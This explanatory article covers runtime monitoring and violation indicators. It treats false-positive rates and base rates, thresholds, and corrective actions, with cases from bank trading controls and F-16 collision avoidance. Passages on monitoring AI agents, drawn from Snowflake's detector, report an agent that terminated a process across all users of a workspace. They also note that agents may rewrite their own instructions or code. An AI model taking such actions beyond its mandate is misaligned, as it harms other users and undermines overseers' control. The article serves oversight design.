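# Automated detection of constraint violations at run time and its use for corrective action

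## What a violation indicator is and how its errors are counted

Runtime monitoring means checking an automated system's behaviour against constraints while it operates. A constraint is any rule, limit or policy that applies to the system, such as a speed limit for a robot, a loss limit for a trader or a ban on sending customer data abroad. A runtime monitor observes the system and judges whether it has broken a constraint. Its output, the violation indicator, is 1 for "violated" and 0 for "not violated". Each 1 is a flag, also called an alarm, alert, exception or denial in different fields. The corrective action is whatever the flag sets off, from a line in a log file to an emergency stop.

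Monitoring supplements the checks that engineers make before a system goes into service. Martin Leucker, who works on runtime verification, a field that generates monitors from formal specifications, gives several reasons why those checks fall short: compilers have bugs, timing and memory can behave differently from what a proof assumed, and some applications are only assembled at run time, from different providers' services. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, add another reason. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that an agent may revise its own memory, plans, instructions or code as it runs, so the running system may differ from the one engineers checked.

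### From an event to a correction

For example, a shop's refund agent operates under the constraint that any refund above €200 needs a supervisor's approval. The agent starts a refund of €450. A logging component writes the amount, the order number and an empty approval field into the trace, the recorded sequence of the system's events or actions. The monitor reads the entry, compares 450 with 200, finds no approval and sets the indicator to 1. Somebody then has to find out why the approval is missing. The agent may have misread the policy, in which case the shop should cancel the payment and fix the agent's instructions. Or the supervisor may have approved the refund by telephone and forgotten to record it, in which case the payment should go out.

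Leucker describes an architecture with separate layers for logging, monitoring, diagnosis and mitigation. It follows an older engineering scheme of failure detection, identification and recovery. In his example, a client program breaks a communication protocol. The monitor detects the violation, the diagnosis finds that the client uses an old version of the protocol, and the mitigation switches the server to that version, a remedy that the flag alone would not have revealed. When time is short, designers often leave out the diagnosis and have the flag trigger an action directly.

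Designers have to settle a good deal before the first flag. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, asks them to specify five things for each monitored condition:

- the constraint or assumption
- the signal that tracks it, and how often that signal updates
- the threshold or decision rule
- the required response and its deadline
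- the authority who confirms or resolves the event

The deadline matters because a correct flag is useless if it comes too late for a safe intervention. Monitors can also fail because of stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts. The framework calls for specifying how they behave when they do.

### The indicator and the truth

Let V be 1 if the system actually broke the constraint and 0 if it did not, and let I be the indicator, which is what the monitor reported. In the telephone approval case, V is 0 and I is 1.

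V is less reliable than the notation suggests. Barke and Murali consider a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires the resource and then delegates work on it to a sub-agent. The log can reasonably place the parent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, so the same run satisfies the rule in one log and violates it in the other. Some rules also depend on predicates such as "rotten food", which a fallible model has to decide. A constraint can also leave something out. An agent that must answer certain emails could read one, leak a password and then reply. It has followed the rule, so V and I are both 0, and the fault lies in how the rule was written.

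Many monitors first compute a number and then convert it to a bit. For quantities that change over time, such as speed or temperature, engineers often write constraints in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always" and "eventually". *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the usual definition of the signed margin, or robustness, of such a rule. Robustness is positive if the signal satisfies the rule, negative if the signal violates it, and zero if the result is inconclusive. Its absolute value measures the degree of satisfaction or violation. The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin in the time window, and that of an "eventually" rule is the largest. If a vehicle must always stay below 50 km/h and its speed reads 42, 47 and 53, the margins are 8, 3 and −3, so the robustness is −3.

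The simplest indicator is 1 when the robustness is below zero and 0 otherwise. The threshold, the score at which the indicator switches, can also be set elsewhere. Raising it to 5 flags any speed above 45 km/h, which gives earlier warning but also flags lawful driving between 45 and 50 km/h. At any threshold, the indicator doesn't record how far the score is from it. With the threshold at zero, 53 km/h and 90 km/h both produce a 1.

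Monitors can also differ in how soon they give a verdict. *mstlo* (2026), a software tool for monitoring signal temporal logic, offers both Boolean verdicts and real-valued scores. In the standard version of either, the tool waits until it has all of the signal the rule covers. It also has an "eager" mode that gives a verdict as soon as the outcome can no longer change. If a rule requires the speed to stay below 50 for ten seconds, a reading of 53 within the first two seconds is enough for this mode to report a violation. A monitor that checks an agent's trace against formal rules may likewise have to return "not yet known" until the outcome is certain.

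Other monitors produce a probability or confidence that a violation has occurred. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) report a small experiment on reducing such a score to a yes-or-no decision. Their prototype monitors traffic between cooperating AI agents and chooses among five responses (allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine). When they replaced these with a choice between allowing and denying, the share of legitimate operations that the system wrongly acted against rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They had not expected this increase, and attributed it to borderline cases, with a confidence between 0.48 and 0.52, that were now denied outright. They were testing their own system, largely on violations they had injected themselves, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The same effect should still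 occur wherever a single threshold falls in a range that contains many scores.

### Four rates and the formula that links them

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of compliant cases that the monitor flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real violations that it fails to flag; many authors report 1 − FNR instead, under the name of recall or detection rate. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that are real violations. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations. With P(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y:

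- b = P(V = 1)
- FPR = P(I = 1 | V = 0)
- FNR = P(I = 0 | V = 1)
- precision = P(V = 1 | I = 1)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-violations that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of violations that it misses. Precision is the share of flags that correspond to real violations, so it applies to the situation of someone who has just seen a flag and doesn't yet know whether it is correct.

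The other three rates determine precision. Out of N cases, bN are violations, and the monitor flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes bN(1 − FNR) true flags. The remaining (1 − b)N cases are compliant, and the monitor flags a share FPR of these, which makes (1 − b)N × FPR false flags. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

This is Bayes' theorem applied to monitors. Suppose a system performs 100,000 actions, 100 of which are violations, and the monitor has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 1%.

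| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve flags are false, even though the monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of compliant actions. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than this monitor's 98.99%.

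Catching every violation (an FNR of zero) would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 90%. When violations are rare, precision depends mainly on the FPR, which must fall to about the base rate before even half the flags are real.

### The base-rate problem in practice

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the classic statement of this problem for computer security. It begins with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and expect a chance near 99%.

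Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few dozen users, which writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision at that FPR is 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision is around 2% even if the detector catches every intrusive record. Axelsson acknowledges that these inputs are assumptions and calls for measurements to replace them. The conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values, because it holds even when the detection rate changes a lot.

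Axelsson worried that this would teach the security officer to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive because most signals are false, while ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes a family of "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond.

Recent figures from Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, are much the same. The company built a detector for dangerous activity by AI agents and reviewed 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 as real detections and found that 561 were authorised engineering and security work. Two more were candidates, and 26 needed further context. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case turned out to be real. Most of the false flags came from work whose mechanics resemble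 an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake warns that these are not production accuracy figures, since the detector selected the sessions. Nor can an FNR be derived from them, because the 610 sessions don't include the violations that the detector missed.

A second, apparently later, post by Snowflake omits the 610-session count and reports new trials. The detector now screens every trajectory (the ordered sequence of an agent's actions) with a light model and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model that has more context. On about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, it flagged three people. One case was real, in which an agent had terminated a process across all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network scanning. On about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job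 is to attack the company's own systems, the detector at first flagged risky activity by every user, but it raised no alerts once it took the authorised scope of their testing into account. In production it handles some 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. False flags are a subset of these, so the FPR must also be below roughly 0.2%. One confirmed case out of three is far too few to estimate precision, but the results are consistent with the formula, because the improvement came from using information about permissions to remove false flags.

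Three other models reviewed every trace in these trials, including those the detector had passed as benign, and people looked at the disagreements. This is the right way to look for misses, but Snowflake gives no count of them. Even a measured miss rate can mislead when it averages over different kinds of violation. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a system for enforcing policies on robots and reports its detection rate by type of violation. The rate ranges from 75.8% for actions that failed to produce their intended result to 24.8% for coming too close to a human, with 50.3% for entering a forbidden zone. The rate for human proximity is low because the monitor responds to it only at a sensitivity setting above 0.7. Only the profile for spaces shared with people has such a setting, and the other profiles ignore the signal by design. Raising the sensitivity in every profile would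 catch more cases but cause more false alarms where there are no people nearby.

### Two thresholds on one monitor

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, show how much difference one threshold can make. They used recorded runs of AI agents to build a finite-state machine, a map of which kind of action follows which. A monitor replays each new run on this map and raises a flag when the "cycle rate", a measure of how much the agent goes round in circles, is too high. The flag predicts that the agent will fail its task rather than break a rule, but its errors are counted in the same way.

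The main example is SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software. It fails on 84.3% of its runs, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 84.3%. A version of the monitor with two rules reached a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, on average after only 32% of the run. The ratio between the two precisions, called lift, is 1.02. The precision formula implies that the monitor also flags about 84% of the runs that succeed. On another set of coding tasks, SWE-smith, the precision was 16% and the lift 1.00. Both monitors therefore did hardly better than flagging every run, and the difference between their precisions is almost entirely due to the base rate of failure.

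Cho and colleagues also tried the cycle rate alone on SWE-agent, at four thresholds. The last column below, which is not in their paper, follows from the other figures and the base rate of 84.3%.

| Threshold for the cycle rate | Precision | Recall (1 − FNR) | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | about 72% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | about 37% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | about 10% |
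| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% |

They recommend the lowest threshold for alerting a human operator and the highest for resetting the agent automatically, where a false alarm throws away a good run. The second recommendation is more convincing. At 0.957 the monitor provides useful information, although the perfect score is based on fewer than 40 flagged runs and would probably drop slightly on a larger sample. At 0.750 an operator would also get alerts about most of the successful runs, and could do nearly as well by assuming that every run will fail.

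### When a flag is worth acting on

Which threshold is right depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability of a violation given everything the monitor has observed. Let C_false be the cost of acting when there is no violation, and C_miss the cost of not acting when there is one, and count correct decisions as free. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

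p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The rule comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which gives a more general form in which correct decisions also have costs. Under the rule, it can be right to act as if a violation happened even when it probably did not. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

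Suppose that in the earlier example of 100,000 actions an unnecessary block costs €10 and a missed violation €190. Blocking an action is then worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above a threshold of 10/200, or 5%. A flag in that example has an 8% chance of being correct, so it is worth blocking every flagged action. This costs €11,890 in total (€9,990 for the 999 false flags and €1,900 for the ten missed violations), compared with €19,000 for doing nothing. If a missed violation cost only €90, the threshold would be 10%, and using the same monitor would cost more than having none. The same comparison gives the false-alarm rate at which resetting a robot breaks even.

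The rule has two weaknesses in practice. It treats C_false as a constant, although according to Axelsson each false alarm also makes people less likely to heed the next one. It also needs p to be a true probability, and many models produce scores that rank cases well but are too extreme as probabilities. For those models, Elkan suggests finding the threshold by experiment. He also shows how to correct a probability when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. The correction multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the new odds of a violation and divides them by the old. Suppose a monitor is trained on data in which half the cases are violations, and it reports a probability of 90% for some action. If only one action in 1,000 is a violation in real use, and nothing else has changed, the correct figure is 0.9%. A threshold that seemed cautious during development would then produce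 mostly false flags.

### What can follow a flag

Corrective actions come in seven broad kinds, which designers often combine:

- Log the event and let the system carry on.
- Notify a person. Passing the case to a person or a higher authority for a decision is called escalation.
- Block the action before it takes effect.
- Substitute a safe action for the one that the system chose.
- Stop the system, or the part of it that is at fault.
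- Reverse an action that has already taken effect, as when a shop takes back a wrong payment.
- Revise the system, for instance by retraining a model, rewriting an instruction or correcting the constraint itself.

A block is hard if the person or system that requested the action cannot override it, and soft if it holds only until someone overrides it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a strict monitor for robots that take their plans from a language model. The monitor checks some conditions before each action and others after it. On any violation, it records the time, the action and the broken condition, halts the robot, and rejects every further action.

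Blocking and substitution prevent a violation from taking effect, while reversal repairs it afterwards. A stop prevents further damage but leaves the existing damage in place. The choice of response determines when the monitor has to run. A shop can reverse a wrong refund next week, but nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read, so a monitor for outgoing email must give its verdict before the agent sends anything. One of Barke and Murali's sample rules for agents is that every irreversible action must follow from an authorised plan. They also want the record of a failed run to be used to improve specifications and workflows. Leucker notes that after a fatal error, a recovery system may only be able to store the diagnosis for people to study later.

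There is little evidence on which of these responses developers choose. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 34 developers of autonomous systems said how they handled violations and errors at run time. Notifying a human operator made up 30% of the answers, handing control to the operator 20%, acting autonomously 16%, adapting the mission 14%, treating the event like a system failure 14%, and taking control away from the operator 3%. Respondents could choose several options and the figures add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all selections, not of respondents. The data date from April to June 2019, the space industry was the largest group in the wider survey, and only 12% of the autonomous components in that survey used machine learning, so the results are weak evidence about today's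 AI agents. Still, about half of the answers send the problem to a person, who will have to work through false flags as well as real ones.

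## Trading desks with warnings that can be overridden and limits that cannot

The simplest violation indicator compares one number with a fixed limit. For example, a bank's trading system might check whether an order is worth more than US$50m before sending it to an exchange. Banks call this a pre-trade control. The comparison is practically never wrong if the data is correct. But the limit is a proxy for the actual constraint, which is that nobody should send an order by mistake, and software can't check that directly. The control therefore wrongly flags a client's genuine order for US$60m and misses a mistaken order for US$40m.

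In trading systems, a hard block cancels the order, while a soft block warns the trader, who can override the warning or cancel the order. A bank can set both on the same quantity, with the soft limit well below the hard one.

Some limits are absolute, such as a value in dollars or a number of shares. Others are relative to the market, such as a percentage of average daily volume (ADV), the number of a company's shares that change hands on an average day. An order for US$50m may be routine for a very large company's shares but enormous for a small company's, and only a relative limit adjusts for that difference. Limits can apply to a single order or to a basket, a group of orders that a trader sends together.

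Citigroup's London trading arm used most of these limits on its Delta 1 desk, which trades derivatives that closely track shares and indices. The limits became public because a trading error on 2 May 2022 led to investigations by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The table gives the main limits on orders going to the bank's trading algorithms, taken from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

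| Quantity | Soft limit on 2 May 2022 | Hard limit on 2 May 2022 | Hard limit after 13 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | US$50m | US$2bn | US$250m |
| Value of the whole basket | US$100m | none | US$4bn |
| One order as a share of ADV | 30% | none | 95% |

There was also a hard limit of 200 million shares per order.

### How US$58m became US$444bn

The error happened on the morning of a public holiday in the UK. A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on the MSCI World index, and a trader wanted to hedge part of the bank's position by selling a basket of European shares worth US$58m. One of the tools for working out such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the order management system, PTE. PTE had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. One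 unit was worth US$7,684.40, and the basket came to about US$444bn, in 349 orders for shares across 13 countries.

The trader did check the total, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The field's price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

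At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. Reading them all would have required scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and overrode them without scrolling. The most useful warning concerned the value of the whole basket, which was far above the soft limit of US$100m. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), this warning was at the bottom of the list. It gave no amount because the missing price prevented PTE from calculating one.

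The FCA writes in its summary that "two hard blocks" stopped US$248bn of the basket, while the PRA counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711. According to the FCA's detailed account, the two blocks are two types of limit, one on the value of an order and one on the number of shares, and together they stopped 58 orders. An order above both limits would produce two alerts, so the two regulators' figures are consistent if seven of the 58 orders exceeded both. The other 646 alerts were soft.

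PTE cancelled only the orders that had exceeded a hard limit. For the remaining 291, it showed a confirmation box with their total value, about US$196bn. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | US$444bn |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | US$248bn |
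| CitiSmart refused, because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | US$7bn |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | US$163bn |
| Stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | about US$25bn |

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in many small pieces, which is probably a large part of why Citigroup sold only US$1.4bn of the US$189bn that began trading. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost US$48m, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6m.

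### Fast alerts and a slow response

Almost at once, between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, CitiSmart produced 284 information alerts, one for each incoming order, because every order was above US$25m. The alerts did not stop the orders. They appeared on a screen for the team that watched the bank's own orders, but that team was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to the desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk was busy with clients' questions about the falling market. It called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation, but did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions.

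Another team monitored all asset classes for signs of disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received from CitiSmart, and those 226 accounted for most of the total value. The team emailed the desk on duty at 09:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system, expecting a position of plus US$1.075bn from the client's trade, but it showed minus US$800m, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after they had started trading.

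Four of the automatic controls helped by suspending the 242 orders in the table. One of them, which stops trading in a share when its price has moved too far since the order arrived, suspended only eight. Citigroup had raised this control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA concludes that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders. Citigroup went back to 5% four days after the error.

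The main gap was the lack of a hard limit on the basket's value. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was US$4bn. The London basket was 111 times that size. The limit on single orders was much less effective because the error was spread over 349 orders averaging US$1.3bn, most of them below US$2bn. A basket limit would also have caused few false alarms, since even a basket hedging the trader's whole US$1.075bn position at once would have been far below US$4bn.

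### Knight Capital's 97 emails

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a warning reached the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, 89 minutes before the damage began. Knight's router divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In the last days of July, the company installed new software for the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

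The old function, Power Peg, originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the function would keep sending child orders indefinitely once it was switched on.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 08:01 | An internal system sends staff emails that mention the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". There are 97 of them before the market opens. |
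| 09:30 | The market opens. The eighth server starts to send child orders for parent orders that are already complete. |
| Soon after the open | Senior staff see a large position building up in an account for trades that the system can't match to an order. |
| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians remove the new software from the seven correct servers, and Power Peg starts on those too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders. |

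The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about US$3.5bn of shares it didn't want and had sold US$3.15bn of other shares short. It eventually lost over US$460m, or roughly US$10m per minute of trading.

Knight had not designed the 97 emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived, but the emails did identify the cause. The SEC concludes that a procedure for including them in the monitoring could have prevented the whole event. That is plausible, since Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. But the important emails are easy to pick out afterwards, and the order does not give the number of harmless messages that staff received on a normal day. If there were thousands, turning them all into alerts would have created the precision problem described in the previous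 section.

Other checks would not have depended on somebody reading the right email. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and stopped the router when the two no longer matched. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a position limit of US$2m, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Staff watched positions on a screen that gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

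The technicians' attempted repair shows the risk of acting before finding the cause. They knew the trouble had started with the new software, so removing it was a reasonable guess. Disconnecting from the market immediately would have been safer, because that works whatever the cause is.

A check on the router's output can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the PRA, a software bug switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders in 2021. In May of that year, the bank's system sent more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's risk staff received no alerts because the check was off. An indicator that stays at 0 can mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor isn't working, so a bank has to test its monitors with orders that should trigger them.

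### What the rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule on pre-trade controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, and it applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The SEC explains its requirements in the Knight order. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent two kinds of order:

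- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's position screen did not meet the standard because it could only show a breach after the trades. The SEC also found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

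The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that trade with algorithms, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's guide, lists the pre-trade controls that the regulation requires: acceptable price ranges, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages and on repeated automatic trades. Firms must also be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, which the FCA calls "kill functionality".

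The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market, but the regulation sets no exact deadline for this human response. At Citigroup, the system issued alerts quickly enough, and a stricter deadline for them would hardly have changed the outcome.

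European regulators have since reviewed how firms apply these rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024) reports the start of a joint review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators, which covered how firms calibrate their limits and use hard and soft blocks. The results, released in July 2025, showed that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) quotes ESMA's finding that practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

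ESMA published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) in February 2026. It describes the review as a response to "the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics", presumably the fall in prices on the day of Citigroup's error. The briefing is not binding. According to CMS's summary, it treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting their algorithms after changes to thresholds, alert triggers or the logic of the kill switch. A retest would not necessarily have caught Citigroup's 15% threshold, which the bank chose deliberately in response to volatile markets and which became a problem because it stayed in place for two years.

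### Whether soft blocks are worth having

The argument for soft blocks is that some very large orders are genuine. The PRA describes one from May 2018, when a client wanted to move its shares from a competitor to Citigroup. The bank had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares in one company at the day's closing price. Each order was 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume and exceeded the exchange's €20m limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff split the purchase in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They didn't see that the sale had been rejected until the auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost US$2.7m.

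The exchange's limit was a hard block, and the loss occurred because it stopped a correct order. Better software would have split the orders in advance, as Citigroup's later did. But the order was 150% of daily volume, so it would also have exceeded the 95% hard limit that the bank introduced in 2022. A hard limit low enough to catch medium-sized mistakes will also stop some genuine client orders, at times when a delay is expensive.

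The argument against soft blocks is that traders click through them. Let m be the share of correct warnings that traders override. The share of mistaken orders that a soft block actually stops is then

(1 − FNR) × (1 − m)

Suppose the system flags 95% of mistaken orders and traders override 60% of those warnings. The warnings then stop 38% of the mistaken orders. A hard block cannot be overridden, so it would stop the full 95%. On 2 May 2022 the soft limits flagged the basket but stopped nothing, because the trader overrode every warning.

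Little is known about the usual size of m. In November 2020, a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a pop-up that correctly warned that some orders would go out with a price limit. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and limit prices. Two internal reviews that year found that nobody in the bank's European share-trading business was monitoring overrides of soft blocks. Citigroup therefore could not have known how many warnings were correct, or how many of the correct ones its traders ignored. These incidents cannot provide an estimate of m either, because they come from a regulator's investigation into things that went wrong, which would not include cases where a trader read a warning and corrected a typing error. The incidents fit Axelsson's worry about false alarms, which also applies to software developers who approve the actions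 of AI agents.

Both regulators criticise the pop-up's design, and it is hard to defend 711 warnings with one button to dismiss all the soft ones. A short message with the total value would have been better. But the trader then saw a confirmation box with the total, US$196bn, and clicked "OK" there too. A clearer pop-up might not have stopped someone who had just checked the amount and believed it was right.

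It makes more sense to use the two kinds of block for different purposes. Baskets above US$100m are common enough on such a desk that most warnings at that level will be false, and with a soft block each false warning delays the trader by only a few seconds. A basket above US$4bn is almost certainly a mistake, so a hard block there rarely stops a legitimate order. For orders in between, a second person can decide. After the 2018 loss, Citigroup stopped traders from sending orders with no price limit unless a senior head of desk had approved them. Approval takes longer than clicking through a warning, which is a disadvantage just before a closing auction, but the person approving has not typed the order and may be more likely to notice a wrong number.

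These controls don't work if traders can change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in an automated system for quoting prices, 31 of them increases. Each change needed approval from a risk committee, but the traders had not asked for it. According to the PRA, they did not know they had to.

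## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters in 2014. The system enforces the constraint that the aircraft must not hit the ground. Because a crash can't be corrected afterwards, the monitor has to predict it. The system then flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds to avoid the crash.

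In controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't respond to it. The pilot may be concentrating on a target, may have lost track of which way is up, or may have fainted because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

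The Air Force first tried warning pilots that they were about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why the warnings failed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often came when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed the warning because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. More training didn't help. An automatic system doesn't have to allow time for a human reaction, so it can wait to act until the pilot can no longer avoid the crash.

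### From the aircraft's position to a fly-up

Griffin and his co-authors worked on the system at Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In their description, the software repeats the first four of these steps continuously:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation system, which uses GPS.
2. It finds that position on a digital elevation map and scans an area ahead, usually in the shape of a fan. In a turn the fan bends into the turn. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground ahead.
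3. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a "fly-up", a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
4. It lays this path over the side view of the ground. If any part of the path touches the ground, the software requests a fly-up.
5. The flight controls roll the aircraft level and pull up, cancelling the pilot's stick movements where necessary. The pilot can override the system.
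6. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is out of danger.

The third step determines when the system acts. The software tests the escape route, so a jet can dive at a mountain without triggering a fly-up as long as the recovery would still clear the mountain. A height buffer allows for prediction errors. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers adjusted the buffers, predictions and recoveries after 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unwanted activations.

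### Why the system waits

A simplified calculation gives the height at which the fly-up has to begin. Let d be the dive rate, r the time needed to roll level, p the duration of the pull-up and m the height margin. Suppose the aircraft keeps descending at d during the roll, and its dive rate then falls evenly to zero. It loses d × r during the roll and d × p/2 during the pull-up, so the trigger height above the ground is

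h = d(r + p/2) + m

If an F-16 is diving at 500 feet per second and needs one second to roll and four seconds to pull up, it loses 1,500 feet during the recovery. With a margin of 100 feet, the fly-up must begin at 1,600 feet, 3.2 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground on its present course.

| Height at which the fly-up begins | Lowest point | Time left for the same recovery |
|---|---|---|
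| 2,600 ft | 1,100 ft | 2.2 seconds |
| 1,600 ft | 100 ft | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,350 ft | hits the ground, still descending at about 190 ft per second | none (0.3 seconds too late) |

The figures from a real recovery are similar. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes an F-22 that dived towards the Pacific in March 2021 at about 800 mph with its nose 42 degrees down, so it was losing about 785 feet of altitude per second. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the jet lost another 2,790 feet, reaching a low of 1,730 feet. These figures fit the formula if the roll took half a second and the pull-up about six seconds.

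No single altitude would work as a threshold, because the trigger height depends on the dive. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two F-16 cases in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes a recovery of an unconscious student pilot that began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (750 mph).

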